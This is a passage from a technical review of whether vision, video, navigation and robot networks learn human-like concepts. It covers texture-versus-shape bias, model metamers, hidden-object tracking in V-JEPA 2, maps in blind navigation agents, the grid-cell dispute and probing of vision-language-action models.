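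Other researchers question whether the patterns should be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as the features of natural images, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers whether the patterns are artefacts. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them, which complicates the idea that people can't perceive the patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has separate directions for, so the features interfere with each other.

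Any of these explanations must still account for how networks of several designs learned to classify normal pictures from examples with the wrong labels. I would therefore conclude only that some patterns help networks classify pictures although people don't use them. I would leave open how many adversarial examples depend on such patterns.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Networks can also differ from people in how they use features that both can see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted them into 16 categories. The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated

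shape share = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks learned from ImageNet's human labels, so a lack of labels can't be the only cause of their preference for texture, although early self-supervised networks also had many texture detectors.

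The labels may not have required the networks to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could combine information only within windows of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show a whole animal. The correct category was still among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. They then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for finding the category. The small-window network scored only 10% on these pictures, even after training on them. When an ordinary ResNet-50 learned from the repainted pictures, its shape share rose from 22% to 81%. The labels had not changed, so the pictures must have caused the increase.

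*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes another change to visual training that makes networks rely on shape. The changed training resembles human development.

### Problems with the test

Later work suggests that the original test exaggerated the preference for texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, 2025) point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, and often included pieces of the other object's outline. People also answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

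*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. When networks trained on ImageNet could choose from all their usual categories, they named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. The shape share, which is the number of shapes identified divided by the total number of shapes and textures identified, does not measure how well a network uses either cue. It is 80% for a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, and also for one that identifies 80% and 20%.

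Kim and colleagues made separate pictures for shape and texture, using categories that people could easily recognise by one or the other. With these pictures and a new scoring method, ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture by smoothing away fine detail, or removed colour. The table shows how much of their normal accuracy people and networks kept after each change.

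| | Shape disrupted, 3 × 3 grid | Shape disrupted, 6 × 6 grid | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 depended much more on small pieces of shape than on texture. Training the same network design with modern methods removed much of its difference from people. CLIP, which learned from captions, was the closest to people, but DeiT, a transformer trained on category labels, was nearly as close. The similarity to people may be partly superficial, because some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the test.

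### Where newer networks stand

A stricter test is whether a network can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with generated pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scored a point only if it recognised both, so guessing among the nine categories would score about 1%.

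Of 86 networks, the best were caption-trained networks such as SigLIP and versions of the self-supervised DINOv2, and they came close to human performance. One SigLIP network scored 77.8%, while a label-trained network of the same general design scored 23.6%, although their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same. A medium-sized DINOv2, trained without labels or captions, scored 61.1%, so a network doesn't need human descriptions to recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts. Kim and colleagues also found that DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, prefer shape to texture.

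Training on repainted pictures had little or no effect on the anagram score, even though it greatly increased the preference for shape on the older test. A network can apparently come to rely less on texture without getting much better at recognizing whole shapes.

These comparisons mix several causes, because the networks learned from different pictures and often had different designs. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the data, size and design fixed and varied only the goal of training. Leaving out a scaling factor, their networks maximised

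α log p(x) + (1 − α) log p(y | x)

where p(x) is the probability the network gives to the picture and p(y | x) is the probability it gives to the correct label. At α = 0 it learns only to predict labels, and at α = 1 only to model pictures. On all six comparisons with people, including shape preference and which parts of a picture mattered most, the most human-like network was somewhere in between, often near α = 0.5. This suggests that labels help, but that learning the structure of the pictures themselves does too.

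Adding a language model to a vision network doesn't by itself produce a human-like preference for shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the original shape and texture pictures to vision-language models that are now a few generations old. When these models answered multiple-choice questions, their shape shares ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with about 60% for CLIP alone. Changing only the prompt's wording could move the share as low as 49% or as high as 72%. The vision networks had evidently represented both cues, and the prompt affected which one the language model used.

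### Pictures that only the network recognises

People and networks may also differ in what they ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with model metamers, which are inputs that produce nearly the same internal numbers in a network as a natural picture or sound. To make one, they started with random noise x′ and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce

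‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖

where x is the natural picture and F gives the network's internal numbers at a chosen stage. Because later stages receive only these numbers, they respond to the noise-based picture as they would to the original. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to tell what the new picture shows.

People could usually recognise metamers from early network stages. With metamers from the last stages of ten networks trained on labelled images, they did little better than chance at choosing among 16 categories, and many of the pictures looked like noise. People had the same difficulty with late-stage sound metamers from two networks trained to recognise spoken words.

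The results varied with training:

- Four self-supervised networks did about as badly at the final stages, although some of their middle-stage metamers were easier to recognise.
- Training on repainted pictures didn't help.
- Training on adversarial examples with the correct labels made late-stage metamers much easier to recognise, but still harder than natural pictures. Adding random changes of the same size during training didn't have this effect.

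Other networks also had trouble recognising the metamers that people couldn't. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks respond to. By contrast, networks of different designs could learn the features in the mislabelled pictures.

Metamers also show how a probe can succeed on ordinary pictures and fail elsewhere. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read object categories from the self-supervised networks, and accepted a metamer only if the classifier gave it the same category as the original. A short rule that correctly finds "dog" in photographs can therefore also find it in images that look like noise to people. That rule would pass the recovery and simplicity tests but fail on unchecked cases. Such images may rarely occur naturally, which would also explain why ordinary training doesn't correct the problem.

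Other comparisons between networks and people also depend on which layer is examined. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that transformers trained on pictures and text matched human judgments best in their middle layers, while convolutional networks matched them best in the final layer.

### What a label leaves open

A label gives a picture's category but not the features a person would use to recognise it. If ImageNet's 1,000 categories are equally common, each label conveys about ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), and many different sets of features can predict the label.

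The networks in the mislabelling, texture and metamer experiments mostly learned from human labels, but they still relied on patterns people don't use or ignored differences people notice. This counts against the simple version of the argument from human text, that learning to reproduce human descriptions is enough to give a network human concepts. The argument could still hold for richer text, because a paragraph about dogs contains much more information than the label "dog" about what dogs are like and how they relate to other things. The results for caption-trained networks fit this possibility, though DINOv2's results show that networks can also learn to recognise whole shapes without captions.

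A network that uses different evidence than people do may still have the concept of a dog. It may group almost all ordinary photographs of dogs together, as people do, and differ from people only on unusual pictures.

### Correcting networks with human judgments

Labels also contain little information about how categories relate to each other. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, measured this by showing people three pictures and asking which was the odd one out. For the network, they paired the two pictures with the most similar representations and counted the third as its choice.

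To make networks agree better with people, they began with a dataset of 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people, covering pictures of 1,854 objects. They used it to adjust the representations x of one large network by a rule of the form

x′ = Wx + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The adjusted network agreed with people on 61.7% of test choices, when the most that any model could be expected to reach was 66.7%. It then served as a teacher. The researchers used it to judge ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures and trained other networks to match its judgments, including how uncertain they were.

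They tested the result on new human choices among three kinds of sets: three broadly different things, three things from the same category, and two things from one category with one from another. The table gives the range across networks. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| Pictures in each set | Agreement before | Agreement after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
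| Things from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A network can score higher than people agree with each other because the correct answer is the majority's choice, which individuals often don't share.

Before the correction, a network trained on category labels scored lowest on broadly different things, only slightly better than guessing, and DINOv2 scored highest. The label-trained network placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the correction, lizards were closer to other animals. Training on labels had made the network separate lizards from fruit, but had done little to make it place lizards nearer to dogs than to fruit.

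Language training wasn't enough to close this gap either. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both pictures and text, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the stronger uncorrected vision networks, but substantially worse than the corrected ones.

The correction also made the networks more useful. When they had to learn categories from a single example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify. So at least some of the mismatch with people was a weakness, and better prediction did not require it.

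The teacher's adjustment is simple in form, which suggests that the teacher's representations already contained much of the information behind human similarity judgments. But W is large, with a million entries for a network that uses 1,000 numbers per picture. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their method ignores how context affects similarity, and that judgments may vary between people and cultures. Agreement about which pictures are similar doesn't establish that a network recognises them from the same evidence as people do, so it can't replace tests with adversarial examples or metamers.

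The method also works only if people can judge the data. Almost anyone can say whether a lizard is more like a dog or a strawberry, but few people could make similar judgments about three vibration recordings from a pump.

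## What video predictors represent about motion and hidden objects

People can judge video more easily than a pump's vibrations, since anyone can see which way a ball is rolling. Simulated videos also come with a record of where every object is, including hidden ones, so researchers can check cases that a viewer couldn't.

### Three ways to predict video

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested three video models that learn in different ways (V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and Cosmos) to see what they retain about an object that has gone out of view.

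*V-JEPA 2* divides a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, and drops some of them. An encoder E turns the remaining blocks x into representations. A second network P, the completion network, then predicts the representations of the missing blocks. (Its developers call this network a predictor, but here that word means the whole model.) Training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where Δ marks the positions of the missing blocks, y is the whole clip, Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Only the missing blocks count. Training doesn't adjust Ē directly, because otherwise the networks could get a perfect score by giving every clip the same representation.

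The encoder can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass, while keeping the path of a moving object. VideoMAE also fills in missing blocks, but it has to reconstruct their pixels, so every visible detail affects its score. Cosmos instead predicts forwards in time. A separate program turns the video into tokens from a vocabulary of 64,000, and Cosmos predicts each token from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

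### Possible and impossible events

By five months old, infants expect an object to keep existing when something hides it. Psychologists learned this by showing infants impossible events, and researchers now test video models in a similar way. The IntPhys benchmark pairs possible videos with impossible ones, in which an object might vanish, change shape or jump to a new place. A model gets a pair right if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%.

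In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for the same distinction inside the networks. They trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. The probes did little better than chance in the early layers. Accuracy rose sharply to roughly 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. All three sizes of V-JEPA 2 showed this jump. The largest version of VideoMAE's successor did too, but the smaller versions didn't show it reliably.

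The jump seems to depend on following events over time. Probes for detecting shuffled frames improved at the same depth, but probes for counting objects didn't. The researchers also stopped the layers around the jump from combining information from nearby places and moments. In the most disruptive version, a probe could account for only 14% of the variation in a ball's direction, down from 97%. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to 62%, while accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs hardly changed.

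How easily a probe can read this information depends on the benchmark and the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used two harder benchmarks. Each scene in IntPhys 2 has two physically possible clips and two impossible ones, and a model gets credit only if it scores both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random scores would succeed in about 17% of scenes, because only one of the six ways to pick two clips out of four is correct. Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) uses pairs of similar clips with opposite answers. A model must get both right, and guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

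The table compares a linear probe, which reads a single average over the clip, with a more flexible one that can compare different moments. LTX-Video generates videos from text by gradually removing noise.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, flexible | MVP, linear | MVP, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
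| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

No training method was clearly best, and the IntPhys 2 results come from only 51 test scenes. The video models pass the recovery test, but it is less clear that a simple rule is enough, because a flexible probe may itself help detect the impossible event.

### How the networks store motion

A physics engine, such as the one in a video game, stores a ball's velocity as a few numbers. For motion across a screen, these could be its horizontal and vertical speeds, v_x and v_y. The engine uses the same numbers to work out where the ball will go next and what it will hit.

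Joseph and colleagues found a different arrangement when they tested networks on simulated videos of a single ball. Speed, √(v_x² + v_y²), was readable from the early layers, but direction became readable only at the jump. The size of the acceleration was also readable early, so the networks don't seem to calculate it from changes in velocity.

To estimate how many dimensions direction takes up, the researchers trained a probe, removed the part of the representation it used, and repeated the process on what was left until new probes did no better than chance. This took about 40–50 rounds for direction at the jump and up to 80 near the output, but only about 20 for whether a video was possible. The two properties were also represented in largely separate parts, although a physics engine would use velocity for both.

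Changing the representation along a single probe's axis left the direction decoded by the probes more than 80° from the target. Changing it along all the probes' axes together brought the error below half a degree. The researchers conclude that the networks, unlike a physics engine, spread physical information over many dimensions and store it separately for different tasks.

Direction is still a human-like concept here, because a linear probe can read it. New probes continued to find it after dozens of removals, so the network stores it redundantly, which makes it easy to read but hard to change. Individual units respond most strongly to particular directions and together cover the full circle, as motion-sensitive cells in primate brains do. However, the researchers looked only for quantities that people already use, such as speed and direction.

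The number of dimensions may vary between models. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, studied a small VideoMAE network and needed only two or three rounds to remove the information about whether a video was possible. But the best probe was only 70% accurate, so there was less to remove. Alam could make the probe classify every video as possible, or every video as impossible, by changing the representation along the probe's axis. This doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the information, because the same probe supplied the axis and measured the effect. Joseph and colleagues also measured the effect of their changes to direction with probes.

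### Pretend actions and reversed videos

Some distinctions between actions depend on small physical details. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of similar size on clips of people handling objects: V-JEPA 2, its successor V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAE v2, and VideoPrism, which learned partly by matching videos with text.

The V-JEPA models were better than VideoMAE v2 at identifying pretend actions, such as pretending to pick something up. Their advantage was largest when the only clue was that the hand didn't touch or move the object. When the researchers played clips backwards, the V-JEPA models were also the most likely to change their answer to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling.

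The researchers then paired each model with the same kind of planner, which controlled a simulated robot. When the images were corrupted or partly covered, the planner completed 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and 1 with VideoMAE v2.

These results suggest that a model doesn't need text to learn fine distinctions between actions, since the V-JEPA models did better than the one trained with text. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models were trained on different videos. V-JEPA 2's training data included the collection that supplied most of the test clips, but the ranking was the same on a second collection of kitchen videos.

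Covering part of an image tests whether a model can still recognise the action, but not whether it keeps track of an object behind the cover, which the SmartVault's owners would need to know.

### A ball in two possible worlds

Xie and Alanwar tested this directly, in an experiment that closely resembles the SmartVault problem:

1. They drew a ball rolling across a screen. At a chosen moment, it either continued or vanished. The two videos were identical except along the ball's path after that moment.
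2. They removed this part of the path from V-JEPA 2's input, so that the input was the same for both worlds.
3. The completion network predicted the representation of the missing region, ẑ.
4. The encoder processed both complete videos, which gave the representations z_present and z_absent for the same region.
5. If ẑ was closer to z_present, they counted the ball as present.

They used 60 scenes for each time point. The table shows how often V-JEPA 2's prediction counted as containing the ball.

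| Test | 0 s after hiding | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball, smallest model | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Moving ball, middle model | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving ball, largest model | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Stationary ball, middle model | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| No ball at any time, middle model | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

A moving ball therefore counted as absent within about 0.3 seconds, whatever the model's size. The mid-sized model did better with a stationary ball, but the ball still counted as present in only 41% of scenes on average from 0.53 seconds onwards. Copying the last view of the ball would have given 97–98%.

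The encoder did much better. When it processed the complete video, a probe detected whether the ball was there with 100% accuracy. In another test, the video showed an opaque box closing over the ball and moving away. For the next 3.5 seconds, a probe identified the box's contents from the encoder's representation with 91–100% accuracy. But when the box opened and the completion network had to predict what was inside, the encoder's probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after about half a second and in none after longer delays.

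If the SmartVault worked like this, a reporter's answer could depend on where the owners attached it. The encoder would contain the information that the diamond was in a closed box, but the prediction of what people would see when they opened the box would mostly leave the diamond out. Even the encoder has only a short memory, because it processes one clip at a time and carries nothing over to the next.

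The encoder also failed in a more realistic test that used videos of real hands with images of coins added. Probes found the coin with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56–59% once the hand closed (chance was 50%).

VideoMAE retained almost nothing, as its large version could reconstruct only the biggest ball, and only for about 0.3 seconds. For Cosmos, the researchers compared the probability that an opening box would reveal a ball with the probability that it would be empty. They corrected this comparison for scenes in which the ball had left the picture instead of entering the box. After about a second, the comparison favoured the ball in 97% of scenes if the box had stayed still, but in only 53% if it had moved.

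Models that generate video have a related problem. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) examined 9,600 videos from 23 models. When an object came back into view, the models typically continued from its last visible state, as if nothing had happened in the meantime.

### How training changes the result

Models that predict representations can keep track of hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar continued to train the smallest V-JEPA 2 on real videos. As in its original training, they hid the same region in every frame of a video. The model then kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. They don't know which difference from the original training caused this.

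The main test left most of the picture visible, while V-JEPA 2's original training hid about 90% of it. When the test hid that much too, the middle model kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it almost at once. The middle model may fill a gap from the surrounding picture when that is visible, and use earlier frames only when it isn't. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers haven't confirmed it.

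They also trained only the middle model's completion network for 3,000 more steps, on simulated scenes in which balls went into boxes. Before this training, when a moving box opened after half a second, the prediction contained the ball in 5% of scenes. Afterwards, it contained the ball in every scene where one was hidden, even when the box opened after almost three seconds, and it almost never showed a ball when the box had been empty. With natural video as the background, the prediction contained the hidden ball in 85–97% of scenes.

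But the network had partly learned to predict by default that hidden balls stay. In a test without a box, the end of the clip showed that the ball's path was empty, yet the network still predicted a ball in 65–100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. A network like this could be a problem for the SmartVault's owners, because it might predict a diamond even when later evidence showed that the diamond had gone.

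The extra training also raised the IntPhys score. To find out why, the researchers tried other kinds of training that used similar scenes but didn't hide the inside of the box.

| Extra training | IntPhys score | Scenes where the prediction contained a ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | At most 17% |
| Balls in boxes, with the inside hidden | 93.3% | 100% |
| Moving objects | 94.3% | At most 30% |
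| Objects that never move | 93.8% | At most 30% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 88.7% | At most 30% |

Training on moving objects gave the highest IntPhys score, although the network still usually lost track of a ball in a box. Even training on scenes in which nothing stayed in place raised the score. A better IntPhys score is therefore poor evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects. The ranking also depended on how the researchers calculated the score, and their version of another standard method didn't reproduce published results.

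The main results come from simple scenes made with one program, which also made most of the scenes for the extra training. Xie and Alanwar haven't run the two-worlds test on real videos of hidden objects, and they didn't test V-JEPA 2.1 or the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls robots.

### Missing knowledge and unfamiliar forms

When a test finds no ball in a prediction, the information may be missing or the test may be looking for it in the wrong form. Xie and Alanwar checked this by measuring where the prediction lay on the line between the two worlds:

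α = (ẑ − z_absent) · (z_present − z_absent) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

α is 0 for the world without the ball and 1 for the world with it. For the middle model and a moving ball, α was 0.43 after 0.53 seconds, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. The prediction retained (0.43 − 0.14)/(0.87 − 0.14), or about 40%, of the trace of the ball that copying would have preserved. The ball counted as absent because the prediction was slightly closer to the world without it.

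A new probe, trained on the predictions themselves, almost always distinguished scenes with a hidden ball from scenes in which the ball had never appeared or had left the picture, so the predictions contain some information about the ball. But the probe might only be detecting what the earlier frames showed, rather than a prediction that the ball is still there.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied video generators that take compressed video as input. Linear probes on one generator's internal state could tell possible videos from impossible ones with about 81% accuracy, but the same kind of probe did no better than chance on the compressed video. The researchers concluded that the generator itself produces this information, even though its own videos can break physical laws. That conclusion is disputed, because the compressed video may already contain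 the information in a form that linear probes can't read.

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, found that the compressed video already contained information about whether events were physically possible. After a fixed calculation of how much each small area changed between frames, a linear probe could pick the possible video from 78% of IntPhys pairs. Ghorbani also studied models that generate human movement, which produce a rough estimate of the final movement at each step. With equally flexible and well-tuned probes, adding an internal layer to this estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although initial probes had seemed to find more information about physics in the layers than in the estimate. The one clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, for which the layers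 of one model added about 0.08 early in the process.

V-JEPA 2 stores the direction of motion in an unfamiliar form, different from a physics engine's, but people understand the concept and a linear probe can read it. Information about the ball in the box was mostly missing from the completion network's prediction, although the encoder had it. The extra training taught the completion network to use that information without changing the encoder. Information about the coin in the closed hand was largely missing from the encoder as well as the prediction.

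V-JEPA 2 often loses track of hidden objects, even though infants understand that such objects still exist. None of these failures involves a concept that people lack, and a better translation into human language can't recover information that the model hasn't kept. The SmartVault argument assumes that an accurate predictor will track a hidden object if the object affects what happens later. But training does little to teach a model to track the object if the model can usually predict well from what is still visible.

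## Concepts in robots and navigating agents

Acting in a world might lead a network to represent places, obstacles and objects that it could ignore if it only predicted video. A video predictor can lose track of a hidden ball and still forecast most of the picture well, but an agent that has to get past a wall it can't see will earn less reward if it keeps no record of the wall.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

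*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested simulated agents that had no vision, hearing or touch and sensed only their position and heading relative to where they started. Each agent started at a random point in a 3D copy of a real house and received the coordinates of a goal, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. It had 2,000 steps to reach the goal, and at each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop.

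The agent was a general-purpose recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from each step to the next as its memory. The researchers rewarded it for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, but did not train it to make maps.

In new houses, the agent reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts. The researchers also scored each route by dividing the shortest possible length by the actual length, with zero for a failure. The agent averaged 62.9%. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits averaged 46%, even when it was always given the better direction to turn. The agent almost never succeeded without memory, and its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

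The agent had learned to detect obstacles. A linear probe applied to its memory identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy. Using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers still gave 96%. A collision can't be detected from a single position reading, so the network must have compared the agent's actual position with its expected one. "Collision" is a human-like concept here because a very short rule can detect it from the agent's memory.

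To test whether the agent's memory held a map, the researchers trained a separate network to draw the house's free floor space within 2.5 metres of the agent's route from the agent's final memory. The overlap with the true floor plan (the IoU used in Network Dissection) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same route. If the true and predicted areas both covered 100 squares, these scores would mean about 49 and 22 squares in common. The map is rough, but much of its accuracy comes from training.

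A second test showed that a network could navigate with this information. The researchers gave the first agent's final memory to a second blind agent, which had learned to use such memories, and had it travel from the same start to the same goal. The second agent took shortcuts and averaged 85.0% on the route score, 13 points more than with a blank memory or one from an untrained network. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start.

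These maps depended on the task. The memory kept less information about detours than about the rest of the route. When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised routes and failed every time in new houses. They also found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, and suspect that sight gives an agent easier ways to reach the goal. So even a network that learns by acting may not learn a concept if it can do the task without it. *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* (2022) likewise attributes the form of an agent's spatial representations to its task and the actions available to it.

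### The dispute over grid cells

Researchers have also compared navigation networks with animal brains. A grid cell is a brain cell that becomes active whenever the animal reaches any point on a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells help animals track their position from their own movements, which is called path integration.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) reported in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* that a network trained on path integration developed similar patterns. The network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat in a 2.2-metre square. It was trained to output the activity of simulated place cells, each active near one location, and head-direction cells, each active when the animal faces a certain way. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units (25%) had grid-like patterns, and 100 retrained networks gave similar results.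 DeepMind, where most of the team worked, announced that the patterns had "spontaneously emerged".

If so, a brain and an artificial network had independently developed the same unusual code, which would strongly support the argument from the structure of the world. But Banino and colleagues reported that the patterns didn't appear without regularisation, such as randomly switching off half the layer's units at each training step.

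In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete replied in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, concentrating on settings that had produced grids before. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grids, even though a single grid-like unit was enough for a network to count as a success.

The main difference was in what the networks had to output. Plain coordinates didn't produce grids, and neither did place cells with a simple bump of activity around one location. Grids appeared when each target cell also had a ring of inhibition around the bump. One version of this target is

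α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²)

where d is the distance from the cell's preferred location, σ_E and σ_I are the widths of the bump and the wider inhibition, and α_E and α_I are their strengths. To see why the ring matters, we can break the target into waves of different lengths. In a simple bump, the strongest component is flat and doesn't repeat. With a suitable ring, the strongest component has a particular wavelength, from which the network can build a repeating lattice.

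The researchers' choice of target width therefore set the spacing of the grid. Even then, grids were hard to produce. In one search of 1,086 runs where theory predicted grids, only one run matched the best-known target, and two repeats with different random starting points failed. Real place cells lack the inhibitory ring, vary in size and often have several preferred locations. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells varied sizes and several locations, the networks still tracked position but no longer formed grids.

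This matters for any claim that a concept emerged spontaneously. Researchers who know which concept they are looking for can adjust a network until the concept appears, and readers may see only the version that worked. To judge the claim, we need to know how many reasonable designs failed and whether the training target already contained the answer. Even the networks' success at representing position is weak evidence of convergence, because they were trained to output it.

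Another of Banino and colleagues' results is stronger evidence on the second point. They put their network inside an agent that learned from rewards to find goals. They could decode the distance and direction to the goal from the part of the agent that chose its actions, although neither was a training target. People use both concepts, regardless of what pattern the network's individual units form.

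Schaeffer and colleagues similarly distinguish the information a network represents from how the network arranges it. Any network that learns to find ripe apples in photographs should represent round red objects in some way, but it can spread that information over its units in many ways. We should expect networks and brains to share the information more often than the arrangement.

Later work has partly restored the case that trained networks learn grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when the networks must track their own movements, encode position well and satisfy biological constraints such as low, non-negative activity. Exactly which constraints are necessary remains unclear. In standard recurrent networks, units with striped patterns seem to do the tracking, and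 the network can work without its grid-like units, whereas in the leading models of the brain, the grid cells do the tracking. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, also suggest that grid cells in brains and networks have different origins.

### Robots that start from a language model

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model. Developers build one by taking a language model that can also process pictures and training it on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", into movements. In some of these models, such as π0.5, a separate network called the action expert produces the movements using the language model's internal state.

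Researchers can steer these robots by changing what seem to be familiar concepts. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed a robot's speed and how high it lifted things by fixing the values of certain neurons. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found dictionary items that matched events in a task. Suppressing these items made robots succeed less often.

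*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes other examples. In one, researchers influenced which object π0.5 chose when it had no instruction. In another, they controlled a robot's gripper with a sparse autoencoder trained on text. The second result fits the argument from human text because it suggests that some distinctions learned from writing remain usable after robot training.

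However, Grant and colleagues point out that an item that seems to represent an object might represent the place where the object usually was during training, and changing the item can't show which. They therefore recorded the internal numbers of five vision-language-action models during one task and wrote them into the same models during another task in a different scene. If the numbers represented the first task as a concept, the robot should do that task with the objects in front of it, but if they represented a path to fixed coordinates, it should repeat the old movements.

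π0.5's movements were closer to the old task's in 99.6% of comparisons, excluding near-ties. Two other models scored over 96%, and the last two scored 52% and 57%. The researchers then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres and tried it on a real arm running π0.5. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the object's old position.

This is good evidence about the layers the researchers changed, but in π0.5 those layers were near the end of the action expert, where we would expect to find movements rather than concepts. Without the recorded numbers, the real arm did go to the moved object. The goal seems to be stored earlier, because when the researchers edited the language-model part instead, four of the five models could again choose the right task without an instruction. Random edits didn't have this effect.

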